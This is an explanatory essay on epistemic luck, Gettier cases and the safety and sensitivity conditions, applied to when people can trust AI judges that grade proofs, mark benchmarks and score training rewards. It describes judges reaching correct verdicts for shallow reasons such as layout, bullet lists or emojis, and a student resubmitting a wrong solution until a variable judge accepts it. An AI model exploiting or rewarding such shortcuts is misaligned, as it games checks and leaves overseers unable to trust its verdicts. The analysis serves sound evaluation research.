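# Epistemic luck, Gettier cases and when an AI evaluator deserves trust

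## What is an AI evaluator, and how can a correct verdict be a matter of luck?

Epistemic luck is luck in having a true belief. A student who correctly guesses "C" on a multiple-choice test has a true belief by luck, and hardly anyone would say that the student knew the answer. For much of the past sixty years, philosophers have studied harder cases, in which a person has good evidence and reaches a true conclusion but still seems to have got there by accident. These cases matter in practice now that AI systems evaluate much of the work that other AI systems produce. An AI evaluator, or judge, is an AI system, usually a large language model, that gives a verdict on some output, such as "accept", "reject" or a score. A judge can agree with human experts nearly every time anyone checks it, but that does not settle whether a person gains knowledge by relying on its next verdict.

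### Where judges work

Researchers use judges to mark benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare AI systems. A legal opinion or a proof has no answer key that a simple program could check it against, and human marking is slow and expensive. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore gives much of the marking to the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The judge receives the task, a reference solution and the answer to be marked, with no indication of who or what wrote the answer. It scores ten aspects, including the correctness of the result, the legal grounding and the terminology. The scores add up to a total out of 100, which the benchmark converts to the German scale of 0 to 18. *BenGER* also compared this judge with human graders on part of the material, ran it three times to measure how much its marks varied, and tried five other judges.

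During training, an evaluator's verdict changes the system it judges. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train research agents, which look for sources and write reports. Each report receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the agent, called the policy, so that high-scoring reports become more likely. The judge, an open-weight model called Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads the question, the report and one criterion at a time, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4. This number is divided by 4 and feeds into the reward, and nobody has to read the report first.

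Companies also use judges to sort outputs by harm. For example, a judge may check a chatbot's replies before users see them and block one that would help someone build a weapon. Its verdict is often yes or no, and if it mistakenly labels a reply "harmless", the reply reaches the user.

### A judge with an excellent record

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 written solutions to mathematics problems. The testers already have a gold label for each solution, which is the verdict they treat as correct when they test the judge. Gold labels usually come from human experts or an exact check. By these labels, 600 solutions are right and 400 are wrong. The judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones.

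| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong solutions | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Total | 578 | 422 | 1,000 |

The judge's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the gold label, is (570 + 392) / 1,000, or 96.2%. Its false acceptance rate (many papers call this the false-positive rate), the share of wrong solutions it accepts, is 8 / 400, or 2%. Of the 578 solutions it accepts, 570 (98.6%) are right. Someone who sees only that the judge has accepted a solution will care most about this last figure.

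A high accuracy score can hide a high false acceptance rate. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI judges grade university-level proofs, describes one judge that approved nearly three-quarters of the flawed proofs. It also cites an earlier evaluation in which judges recognised more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would still score about 92% for accuracy on a test of 950 correct solutions and 50 invalid ones, because so few of the solutions are invalid.

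The judge in the running example is better than some that researchers already recommend. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap open-weight models grade 1,000 candidate proofs of Olympiad problems with access to a reference solution. The gold label was a human grade, and a pass meant at least 6 points out of 7. When a proof had to satisfy all three models, the verdicts agreed with the human graders 87.9% of the time. The published rates work out at 45 false acceptances among 659 failing proofs and 76 false rejections among 341 passing ones. For comparison, a judge that failed every proof would have agreed 65.9% of the time. Grayzel cautions that agreement with graders does not certify that a proof is correct. This also applies to the running example, because a gold label is somebody's answer and can be wrong. For the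 rest of the example, we assume that the labels are right, so any remaining problems have another source.

### Justified true belief

A mathematician who has no time to read a solution believes it is correct because this judge accepted it. The solution is correct, but does the mathematician know that it is?

A well-known definition of knowledge answers yes. In the form that Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out in order to attack it, a person S knows that P if and only if:

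1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The solution is correct, the mathematician believes so, and a record of 98.6% among accepted solutions looks like ample justification.

This definition has a shorter history than popular accounts suggest, which often trace it to Plato and treat it as the orthodoxy of two thousand years. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) surveyed English-language textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many authors held that knowing and believing were different acts of the mind, so knowledge could not be built out of belief. The search for exact conditions grew out of British debates in the 1940s and 1950s, and Gettier was answering recent proposals, particularly those of A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm.

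The answer was three pages long and used two examples. Both examples rest on two assumptions that most people would grant. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, sees that P entails Q, and accepts Q for that reason, they are also justified in believing Q.

In the first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, the company will hire Smith, who also has ten coins in his pocket but doesn't know it. Smith's conclusion is therefore true, and he believes it on good grounds. Yet he plainly does not know it, because his grounds concern the coins in Jones's pocket and the conclusion is true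 because of the coins in his own.

The second example works the same way. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is actually driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Bertrand Russell gave a simpler case before Gettier. In Russell's *My Philosophical Development* (1959), a man looks at a stopped clock, which he believes is going, when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but it isn't knowledge. Russell used the case to show that true belief falls short of knowledge, not to challenge the role of justification. But if the clock has always kept good time, the man also has a decent justification, and the case shows, as Gettier's do, that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

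The gap exists because good grounds can support a falsehood, so a belief can have good grounds and be true for an unrelated reason. Requiring grounds that guarantee the truth would close the gap, but then people would know next to nothing about the world, and no judge with even one false acceptance in its record could give anyone knowledge. Another early proposal was to forbid reasoning through a false belief, as Smith does when he relies on the belief that Jones will get the job. An example that the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1967, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Luck*, shows that this is too weak. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck and that he is holding one, so he believes it will light. His match is the first defective one ever, and striking it would not be enough to light it, but a freak burst of radiation sets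 it alight at just that moment. All of Pete's evidence is true, and it consists of a perfect track record. The mathematician also relies on a perfect, or nearly perfect, track record.

### Luck between the evidence and the fact, and luck in the surroundings

The clock's hands no longer move with the time, so they show the right time only by coincidence. In the coin and match cases too, only luck connects the person's evidence to the fact that makes the belief true.

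A belief can also be true by luck when the fact causes it in the ordinary way. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man named Henry who is driving through the countryside with his son and naming what they see. Henry, who has excellent eyesight, sees a barn in full view and says that it is a barn. But the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and has not yet seen one. The barn in front of him is real and causes his belief through his eyes, but he would have called a façade on that spot a barn too. Goldman thought that most people, on hearing about the façades, would withdraw the claim that Henry knows. He had earlier proposed that knowledge requires a causal connection between the fact and the belief, and he conceded that this proposal could not explain Henry's case, where that connection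 is present.

The intuition is less firm than the one about the clock, and some philosophers say that Henry does know. On Goldman's account, Henry must be able to tell the actual situation apart from relevant alternatives in which he would be wrong, and the façades make one such alternative relevant. It is unclear whether that alternative would still be relevant if the only façades were in Sweden, or if Sweden once had a single façade that is now gone. Goldman left open whether there is a correct answer.

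A judge can be in either position. Luck in the surroundings could affect a judge that checks each step of a proof but cannot tell when an author has misquoted a theorem. In the test of 1,000 solutions, that flaw might account for all 8 false acceptances. Suppose someone now draws a proof for the judge from a folder in which nearly every proof relies on a misquoted theorem, and this proof is one of the few that quote it correctly. The judge checks the steps, finds them good and accepts the proof. Its verdict comes from the merits of this proof, just as Henry's belief comes from the barn, but it would have accepted almost any other proof in the folder.

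### Harmful and harmless luck

Nearly everything people know depends on some kind of luck, so not all luck can rule out knowledge. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robber's mask slips during a hold-up and the bank teller sees that the robber is the president of the bank. The teller was very lucky to get that evidence, but she still knows who the robber is, because a clear view of his face leaves little room for error. In 1992, the philosopher Mylan Engel distinguished evidential luck, which is luck in having the evidence, from veritic luck, which is luck in the belief's being true given the evidence. On Engel's view, only veritic luck is incompatible with knowledge.

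The user of an AI judge can be lucky in a harmless way. Suppose a colleague accidentally leaves the reference solution to a problem in a shared folder, and the judge is given this solution, so it can check a submitted proof line by line instead of guessing. The user is lucky that the file was there, but once the judge has it, the verdict is not a matter of luck.

Pritchard (2015) defines veritic luck more precisely in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*. A true belief is lucky in this sense if it is false in a wide class of close possible worlds where the person forms it on the same basis. A close possible world, or nearby case, is a situation that differs little from the actual one and could easily have happened instead. The more closely the cases in which the person goes wrong resemble the actual one, the luckier the true belief. Philosophers have proposed two conditions to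 rule out such luck. Safety requires that the belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false. Sensitivity requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false.

On this account, luck differs from low probability. Pritchard compares a lottery ticket with a bet, at similar odds, that Pritchard will win the Olympic 100 metres. Both will almost certainly lose. Losing the lottery is still a matter of bad luck, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently, whereas a great deal about the world would have to change for Pritchard to win the sprint. Similarly, the 98.6% in the running example is how often an accepted solution is right, and it does not measure how much would have had to change for this particular acceptance to be a mistake.

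### A Gettier case for a judge

In the mathematician's case, the accepted proof is correct. But suppose the judge never followed the argument and accepted the proof because of its layout: numbered steps, "hence" at the start of each line, and a boxed conclusion. Suppose also that 570 of the 600 right solutions in the test had this layout, as did 8 of the 400 wrong ones. A judge that responded only to the layout would then have produced every figure in the table above. The layout is a shortcut, a feature that is associated with right answers in the test data but does not make them right.

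This resembles the stopped clock case. The mathematician has a true belief and a respectable reason for it, but the verdict did not depend on whether the proof was correct. If someone changed a plus to a minus in the fourth step and kept the layout the same, the judge would accept a wrong proof.

One could object that this isn't luck, because people who reason carefully may also write tidily. Tidy layout would then be real but indirect evidence of a good proof, whereas the hands of a stopped clock are no evidence of the time. The objection has some force, and it shows that the answer depends on which nearby cases one considers. The acceptance was no great fluke if the alternative is another proof by an equally careful author, but the mathematician was lucky if the alternative is the same proof with a slip in it, which could surely have happened easily. Someone who wants to know whether this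 proof is correct has reason to worry about the slip.

Real judges give reasons much like this. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a person who froze during a presentation, one sympathetic and the other clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply has a bulleted list. On one set of human preferences, Lai and colleagues compared judges' explanations with reference explanations based on human reviewers' comments. Two of the judges were almost equally accurate. RRM-32B, a specialised judge, chose the right reply 74.7% of the time, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode did so 76.0% of the time. But among their correct choices, the explanation missed the reference reason in 59.0% of cases for RRM-32B and 11.7% for GPT-5.

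*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example. A user asked for advertisements for "Tips", with a count limit of 100. Two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o3-mini, both preferred the same response as the human expert. The expert noted, among other things, that the losing response left out the name and exceeded the limit. The larger model, o3, found both faults. The smaller model praised the winning response for its emojis and for the label "Under 100 Characters" on its advertisements, without checking whether the label was accurate.

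These findings don't prove that a judge was lucky whenever its reason differs from the reference, since there can be more than one good reason to prefer a reply. The explanation a language model writes also may not describe what produced its verdict. A judge may give a shallow reason but have responded to something better, or the reverse. Still, the usual way of training judges would do little to prevent lucky verdicts. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that training based only on the verdict cannot distinguish a well-supported judgment from a flawed one that reaches the same answer. The same flawed reasoning produces wrong verdicts in other cases. In an example from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three judges favoured a research report for its fresh citations and concrete benchmark figures. The marking scheme gave the most weight to explaining why one training method outperformed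 another, which only the other report did.

### Who is supposed to know?

The question about an AI judge is mainly whether the person who relies on its verdict knows that the output is right. In Russell's example, the clock has no beliefs, and the person who fails to know the time is the man who looks at it. None of the cases here requires us to decide whether a language model has beliefs, or whether the judge itself knows that the proof is correct. The judge's inner workings still matter, because they are part of the basis for the person's belief.

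Luck can therefore affect the judge's verdict without affecting the user's belief, or the user's belief without affecting the verdict. If the mathematician also reads the proof and follows every step, she knows that it is correct, even if the judge accepted it because of its boxed conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar version of Gettier's second example, in which Smith is drinking espresso in Barcelona with Brown. Smith's false belief about the Ford no longer matters, because Brown's presence gives Smith a second, sufficient ground. Conversely, a judge may check a proof without fault while a misaligned spreadsheet shows the mathematician the verdict on the proof in the next row. If both verdicts happen to be "accept", her belief is correct only by luck, like that of someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment.

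It also matters what the belief is about. The mathematician may know that this judge was right about 96.2% of the test solutions, and that 98.6% of those it accepted were correct, without knowing that the proof on her desk is correct. A researcher who trains a policy on a judge's scores, as in *DEEPRUBRIC*, may believe only that high-scoring reports are good, without forming a belief about any individual report. That general belief can also be true by luck, if the reports so far happen to be ones the judge scores accurately.

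## What do the safety and sensitivity conditions require of a verdict?

Suppose a mathematician believes that a solution is correct because a judge accepted it. Whether she was lucky depends partly on what would have happened in other situations, such as what verdict the judge would have given if the fourth step had contained a slip. Philosophers describe these situations as possible worlds, some closer to the actual one than others. On the usual account, the sentence "If she had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true because the glass breaks in the closest worlds where she drops it, which have a stone floor and ordinary gravity, as her kitchen does. Worlds where someone has covered the floor with mattresses are further away, so they don't affect whether the sentence is true.

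"A □→ C" means that if A were true, C would be true. Below, p is any claim, B(p) means that the person believes p, and ¬ means "not".

### Sensitivity and adherence

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows p if p is true, she believes it, and two conditionals hold:

- Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p). If p were false, she would not believe it.
- Adherence: p □→ B(p). If p were true, she would believe it.

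A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* notes that Nozick used "sensitivity" for the two conditions together and "variation" for the one about false claims, which philosophers now call "sensitivity".

The man who reads the stopped clock fails the sensitivity condition, because he would still have believed it was noon if it had been ten past twelve. The mathematician also fails it if her judge responds only to layout, because she would still have believed a tidy solution if it had contained an error.

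For Nozick, adherence requires the belief to accompany the truth throughout the close worlds, not only in the actual one. On David Lewis's account of these conditionals, the mathematician would meet the condition just because p is true and she believes it, since the closest world to ours is our own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Nozick rejected this result. On his view, she would fail adherence if the judge would have rejected the same correct solution in a different font.

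Nozick showed with an example that these two conditionals are still too crude. *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (Zhao, 2025) examines the example in detail. A grandmother sees her grandson when he visits and can tell that he is well. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her he was well, to spare her. She would then still believe that he was well, so her belief is not sensitive. But she surely knows that he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick's remedy was to hold the method of forming the belief fixed. Her actual method is looking, and if he were ill and she looked at him, she would not believe that he was well.

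There are two places to put the method. If B_M(p) means that she believes p by method M, the condition could be either of these:

- (¬p and she uses M to settle whether p) □→ ¬B_M(p)
- ¬p □→ ¬B_M(p)

Both versions give the right result for the grandmother. But suppose her eyesight is so poor that she could mistake a sick boy for a healthy one, so her belief is true by luck. With the method only after the arrow, her belief still counts as sensitive, because if he were ill she would be relying on her family's word rather than her eyes. With the method before the arrow, we have to imagine her looking at a sick grandson, and her belief fails the test. Zhao concludes that the method belongs before the arrow in this case, but that no single placement gives the right answer in every case.

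For AI judges, it matters whether the sensitivity condition mentions the method before the arrow or only after it. Suppose a judge accepts every solution, but a separate program, unknown to the mathematician, deletes wrong solutions before they reach the judge. If a solution had been wrong, she would never have seen a verdict on it. With the method only after the arrow, her belief is therefore sensitive even though the judge contributes nothing. Testing the judge itself requires the version with the method before the arrow, because that version concerns what the judge would do if it were given a wrong solution.

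### Three versions of safety

Safety starts from the belief rather than the falsehood of p. Its three main defenders, Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, agree that a person who knows p could not easily have believed it falsely, but they state the condition differently. In this table, N is the set of nearby worlds, V is the smaller set of very close ones, and the plain arrow → is an ordinary "if ... then" about a single world.

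| Version | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sosa | B(p) □→ p | If she were to believe p, it would be true. |
| Williamson | In every world in N: B_M\*(p\*) → p\* | In every nearby case where she believes p, or a claim p\* like it, by the same or a similar method M\*, the claim is true. |
| Pritchard | In every world in V and most worlds in N: B_M(p) → p | Where she forms the belief in the same way, it is true in all very close cases and in most of the other nearby ones. |

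Sosa, like Nozick, takes the conditional to cover all the close worlds where the person believes p by the same method, so he allows no false belief in any of them. Williamson doesn't either, but Pritchard allows a few as long as they are not too close. Pritchard treats luck as a matter of degree, so that someone is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses them by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre. Suppose the mathematician could have received any of a hundred solutions, and the judge would have wrongly accepted one of them. If all hundred cases are close, her belief that the solution on her desk is correct is unsafe for Sosa and Williamson. For Pritchard, it depends on how close she came to receiving the bad one.

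Only cases where the judge forms the belief can make it unsafe. If she could easily have rejected this correct solution, she would have missed a true belief but not formed a false one. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a belief based on an algorithm's output is safe if it is true in the similar worlds where the algorithm gives the same output. The paper suggests that machine learning is a promising place to apply such a theory, because these systems represent the world mathematically, which makes similarity easier to measure. However, a measure of similarity helps here only if it picks out what could easily have happened. Two proofs may have nearly the same numerical representation inside a model even though nobody could easily have written one in place of the other.

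For Williamson, whether a case is similar enough to count when judging safety depends partly on whether we are already inclined to say that the person knows. He therefore does not offer safety as a method for determining who has knowledge, because we cannot work out which cases are close first. Pritchard's version is meant to avoid this circularity.

### Why the conditions are not equivalent

Sosa's version of safety ("if she believed p, p would be true") and sensitivity ("if p were false, she would not believe p") are not equivalent, although each looks like the contrapositive of the other. In ordinary logic, a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive, but *Beware of Safety* explains that this does not hold for conditionals about what would have happened. In an example from Lewis, Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away because of her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone.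 The contrapositive, that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, is false, because he would have gone if she had not been there.

A belief that p is sensitive if the person would not believe p in the nearest world where p is false, however remote that world is. It is safe if p is true in the nearby worlds where the person believes it. A belief can therefore be safe but insensitive when p is false only in remote worlds and the person would still believe p in the nearest of them.

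In Sosa's example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise building and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed. The bag doesn't get stuck in any close world, so his belief is safe, and it seems obvious that he knows where the bag is. But if he had dropped the bag and it had not arrived, it would have been stuck in the chute, and he would still have believed that it was in the basement. His belief is therefore insensitive if we put the method in the antecedent of the sensitivity conditional. If we put the method only in the consequent, as Zhao points out, the nearest world where the bag is not in the basement may be one where Ernie was busy and never dropped it. He would then not have believed that it was there, so his actual belief counts as sensitive.

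A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. In an example from Goldman, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct figure, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief passes the bare sensitivity condition. But in another close world she reads the thermometer and believes a wrong figure, so her belief is unsafe.

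### The lottery ticket

Suppose a woman holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery. The draw has taken place, but she has not heard the result. Based only on the odds, she believes that her ticket has lost, and she is right. Most people say she does not know this, even though her chance of being wrong was only one in a million.

Sensitivity explains why. If her ticket had won, she would have had the same information about the odds and would still have believed that it had lost.

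Safety can explain it too, if we are careful about which worlds count as close. The world where her ticket wins is very close, as in Pritchard's comparison of the lottery with the sprint, and her belief is false there, so her actual belief is unsafe by Sosa's and Williamson's standards. Pritchard needs his clause about very close worlds to get the same result. If safety required only that the belief be true in most nearby worlds, the lottery belief would pass, since the ticket loses in nearly all of them.

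This explanation may make too many beliefs count as unsafe. Almost any event has some chance of happening, and if every such event happens in a close world, hardly any belief about the future is safe. Yet people say they know that some unlikely things will not happen, for example that a monkey at a keyboard will not type out *War and Peace*.

Williamson takes "safe" to mean that the bad event happens in no close world, rather than that its probability is low. If a man was shot, he was not safe from being shot, however small the risk had been. If he was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by everyone else, he was safe from being shot. Neither inference would hold if "safe" meant "at small risk", because unlikely things happen and small risks add up. A belief can also be safe when its probability is tiny. Suppose someone uses the name "Lucky" for whichever ticket will in fact win. On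 Williamson's view, she knows before the draw that Lucky will win, although that ticket has the same tiny chance as all the others.

This reply distinguishes safety from probability, but it provides no independent way to tell which unlikely events are close. We can call the lottery win close because very little would have to change for it to happen, and the monkey's novel remote because so much would, but many cases fall in between.

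In the test of 1,000 solutions, 8 of the 578 that the judge accepted were wrong. So 98.6% of its acceptances were correct, whether or not its errors resemble the lottery. If the judge makes random slips that could affect any solution, each acceptance is like a lottery ticket with rather poor odds, and an error on the solution on the mathematician's desk was a close possibility. If all 8 errors came from misquoted theorems, and the mathematician's solution belongs to a kind that quotes no theorems, an error may have been remote.

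### What error rates have to do with it

Each condition has a counterpart among the judge's test results.

| Condition | Nearest rate | In the test of 1,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects | 392 / 400 = 98% |
| Adherence | Share of right solutions that the judge accepts | 570 / 600 = 95% |
| Safety | Share of accepted solutions that are right | 570 / 578 = 98.6% |

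"Sensitivity" can mean different things to statisticians and to Nozick. When "right" is the positive result, statisticians use "sensitivity" for the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, which is 95% here and corresponds to Nozick's adherence. They use "specificity" for the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, which corresponds to Nozick's sensitivity. If a tester treats "flawed" as the positive result, as someone looking for errors might, the two statistical names swap.

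In *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge*, Genin connects Nozick's conditions with the two kinds of error in classical hypothesis testing. A Type I error is believing the hypothesis of interest when it is false, and a Type II error is failing to believe it when it is true. If the hypothesis is that a solution is right, accepting a wrong solution is a Type I error and rejecting a right one is a Type II error. Avoiding Type I errors corresponds to sensitivity, and avoiding Type II errors corresponds to adherence.

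The rates for sensitivity and adherence describe how the judge treats wrong and right solutions separately. The share of accepted solutions that are right also depends on how many were right to begin with. The odds that an accepted solution is right are

(0.95 / 0.02) × (600 / 400) = 47.5 × 1.5 = 71.25,

which is the 570 to 8 in the test. The factor 47.5 is the likelihood ratio: the judge is 47.5 times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. Now give the same judge 1,000 solutions of which only 100 are right. It accepts 95 of those and 18 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 84% of the accepted solutions are right, although the judge has the same 95% and 98% as before.

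In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush works through a more extreme case, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. One in a thousand of a factory's widgets is defective. An inspector called Smith approves every widget without looking, and he is right 99.9% of the time. Another inspector uses a detector that errs once in a thousand times on good and defective widgets alike, so she is also right 99.9% of the time. Smith's likelihood ratio is 1, because he is as likely to approve a defective widget as a good one. Hers is 999. Given 10,000 widgets, half of them defective, she will make about 10 mistakes and Smith will make 5,000. Like Smith's approvals, the verdicts of an AI judge that accepted everything would carry no information about the answer being judged.

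The rates still only resemble the conditions. A rate is an average over the solutions in a test, while the conditions concern what could have happened with this particular solution. The judge that looks only at layout rejects 98% of the wrong solutions in the test. But if the mathematician's tidy solution had a slip in it, which is probably the nearest way for it to be wrong, that judge would always accept it.

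### Roush's probabilistic tracking

Roush has proposed a version of Nozick's theory that makes the connection with rates official. It keeps the idea of tracking and replaces the conditionals with conditional probabilities. A person knows p by tracking if p is true, she believes it, and

P(¬B(p) | ¬p) > 0.95 and P(B(p) | p) > 0.95.

The vertical bar means "given that". *Tracking the Evidence* applies these conditions to lottery tickets. Someone who goes by the odds believes that a ticket has lost whether or not it has. The probability that she does not believe it, given that the ticket has won, is therefore zero, and her belief fails the sensitivity condition. If we read the test rates as probabilities, the mathematician who believes whatever her judge accepts passes the sensitivity condition with 0.98. She fails the adherence condition because her probability is exactly 0.95 and the condition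 requires more than 0.95. We should not make much of this narrow miss, since the threshold is a choice.

Conditional probabilities are attractive because a tester can estimate them by counting, without deciding which possible worlds most resemble ours. But Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's book of the same name, argues that replacing Nozick's conditionals with them loses something important. The ordinary formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. Yet people often reason sensibly about what would have happened in circumstances that had no chance of arising. More general theories of probability can repair this, but a deeper problem is that conditional probabilities obey different logical laws from Nozick's conditionals. On the probabilistic reading, for example, "if p and q,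 then r" is equivalent to "if p, then if q, r", and Arló-Costa knows of no system of counterfactual conditionals in which that law holds. He therefore calls the substitution "a change of theme".

With a judge, the exchange replaces the nearest way of being wrong with an average over all the ways, weighted by how common each one is. A judge could therefore achieve an excellent rate on a test set full of blatant errors, and the result would not show whether it catches small ones, which are the nearest errors and the hardest to catch.

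Genin finds the same difficulty in ordinary statistics. Suppose a researcher tests whether an average is exactly zero, and sets the test so that it wrongly indicates a non-zero average only 5% of the time. The test will easily detect an average far from zero but will nearly always miss one that is only slightly off, and however much data she collects, some averages will still be too close to zero to detect reliably. Genin calls it ad hoc to count only the detectable averages as "nearby". It would be just as ad hoc to count a wrong proof as a nearby case only if the judge would catch it.

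Roush accepts that a simple conditional probability cannot express what a person is disposed to believe. The two formulas simplify the full theory, which requires the probabilities to be high across a set of probability functions. This brings the theory closer to Nozick's idea, but someone has to decide which functions belong in the set. Arló-Costa remarks in the review that these decisions play the same role as comparisons of similarity between worlds.

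The method also needs an accurate description, whichever theory one prefers. Genin considers a researcher who keeps collecting data and testing until the result is significant. Each test has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, but she is certain to get one eventually. Similarly, a student might resubmit a wrong solution to a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run. If the judge accepts it 2% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A mathematician who relies on the final "accept" is using the method "believe what the judge accepts at least once in 50 attempts". If she sees only that verdict, she may think her method is "believe what the judge accepts", which is far more sensitive.

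### Theorems are true in every world

Mathematical claims cause trouble for all these conditions. In an example from Pritchard, a man called Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a calculator and believes its answer, 156. The calculator is broken and produces numbers at random, so his belief is true only by luck. But 12 × 13 = 156 is a necessary truth, so there is no possible world where he believes it falsely, and his belief is trivially safe. The sensitivity condition doesn't help either, because it concerns worlds where the claim is false, and there are none. Nozick conceded that the condition could not apply to necessary truths. In Roush's version, P(¬p) is zero, so the ordinary formula for the sensitivity condition is undefined.

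An AI evaluator that judges proofs can put its user in Mathema's position. If it accepts proofs at random and happens to accept a proof of a true theorem, a user who believes the theorem as a result has a trivially safe belief.

The difficulty is smaller when the judge marks work, because the user may then believe something contingent. "This theorem is true" is a necessary truth, and so is "this sequence of symbols is a valid proof", since the same symbols under the same rules could not have been invalid. But "the proof that the student handed in is valid" is contingent, because the student could have handed in a different one. A teacher who holds the contingent belief can ask what would have happened if the proof had been wrong, but someone who uses a judge to find out whether a conjecture is true cannot.

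Pritchard and Williamson deal with the problem by globalising safety, which means counting false beliefs in other claims as well as in p. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, sets out the two proposals:

- Pritchard: in all nearby worlds where she forms any belief on the same basis, that belief is true.
- Williamson: in all nearby worlds where she forms a belief in a claim close to p, on a basis close to the actual one, that belief is true.

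Mathema's belief now fails the condition, because the calculator could easily have displayed 157 and he would have believed it. The random judge's verdict fails too, because the judge could easily have accepted an invalid proof of some other claim. The repaired condition depends on whether the same method could easily have given a false verdict on a similar question, rather than on whether this theorem could have been false.

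In a blog post called *Epistemic luck*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a belief can be true in all nearby worlds and still fall short of knowledge. He imagines a nineteenth-century astronomer who uses Newton's laws to work out whether two asteroids will collide. The laws give the correct answer, "no", but they predict the wrong paths, and the real reason the asteroids will miss each other involves general relativity. The astronomer's belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge, even though nothing about the asteroids or the laws of nature could easily have been different.

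A defender of globalised safety could reply that the same calculation would have gone wrong for some other pair of asteroids. Schwarz expects such replies and thinks they miss the point, because saying that Newton's laws "happen to" give the right answer does not mean that they give a wrong one in some close world. The astronomer relied on a normally reasonable assumption that was false. Given that it was false, the evidence did not support the conclusion, so it was luck that the conclusion was true. A judge that used a false lemma to check a proof and still reached the right verdict would be in the same position. The account does need some allowance for approximation, since engineers use Newton's laws and know that their bridges will stand.

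Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, also doubt the repair and argue that Pritchard's recent move from avoiding luck to avoiding risk does not help. They entertain the radical suggestion that the fault in these cases lies in how the person believes rather than in a failure to exclude luck or risk. On that view, necessary truths would pose no special problem for safety.

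Anyone who accepts globalised safety has to say which questions count as similar. The philosopher Sven Bernecker described a soccer bar where the regulars always know who won, lost or drew but are often wrong about the exact score. Mia asks a customer about a match and learns that it was a draw. She seems to know this, yet the customer could easily have told her a score instead, and she might have believed a wrong one. An AI judge may likewise be reliable about whether a proof passes but poor at giving it a mark out of 7. It would be strange if its inaccurate marks stopped anyone from learning that a proof had passed. A defender of globalised safety can reply that "it was a draw" and "it was 1–1" answer different questions, or that Mia's basis was the customer's statement that it was a draw.

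Zhao argues that no such ruling will work in every case, and gives a pair of examples. In one, Roger's friend Novak works for MI6 and answers his questions about it. Novak is reliable on every topic except one. He wrongly believes that MI6 keeps human brains alive in vats and feeds them artificial experiences, and to hide this he tells Roger that it does not. Roger believes him, and his belief is true by luck, since Novak's lie cancels out his mistake. But the belief is true in all nearby worlds because the technology is impossible, and Novak's other answers are reliable. Roger's belief can be shown to be unsafe only by counting another belief he could easily have formed, the false belief that Novak believes what he says.

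The other example is Stella, a schoolteacher whose religious faith leads her to reject evolution. She respects the scientific evidence, so she prepares her lesson from reliable sources and teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The school also requires her to pretend that she believes it. Her pupils seem to learn this from her, but they too could easily have formed the false belief that their informant believes what she says. If that false belief counts against safety, the pupils don't know what Stella taught them. If it doesn't, Roger's belief is safe despite his luck. Any rule about similar claims therefore seems to give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

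One could object that Stella's lesson follows the evidence, while Novak's answer follows from his mistake. That seems a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it concerns why each statement was true, which a list of similar claims does not capture.

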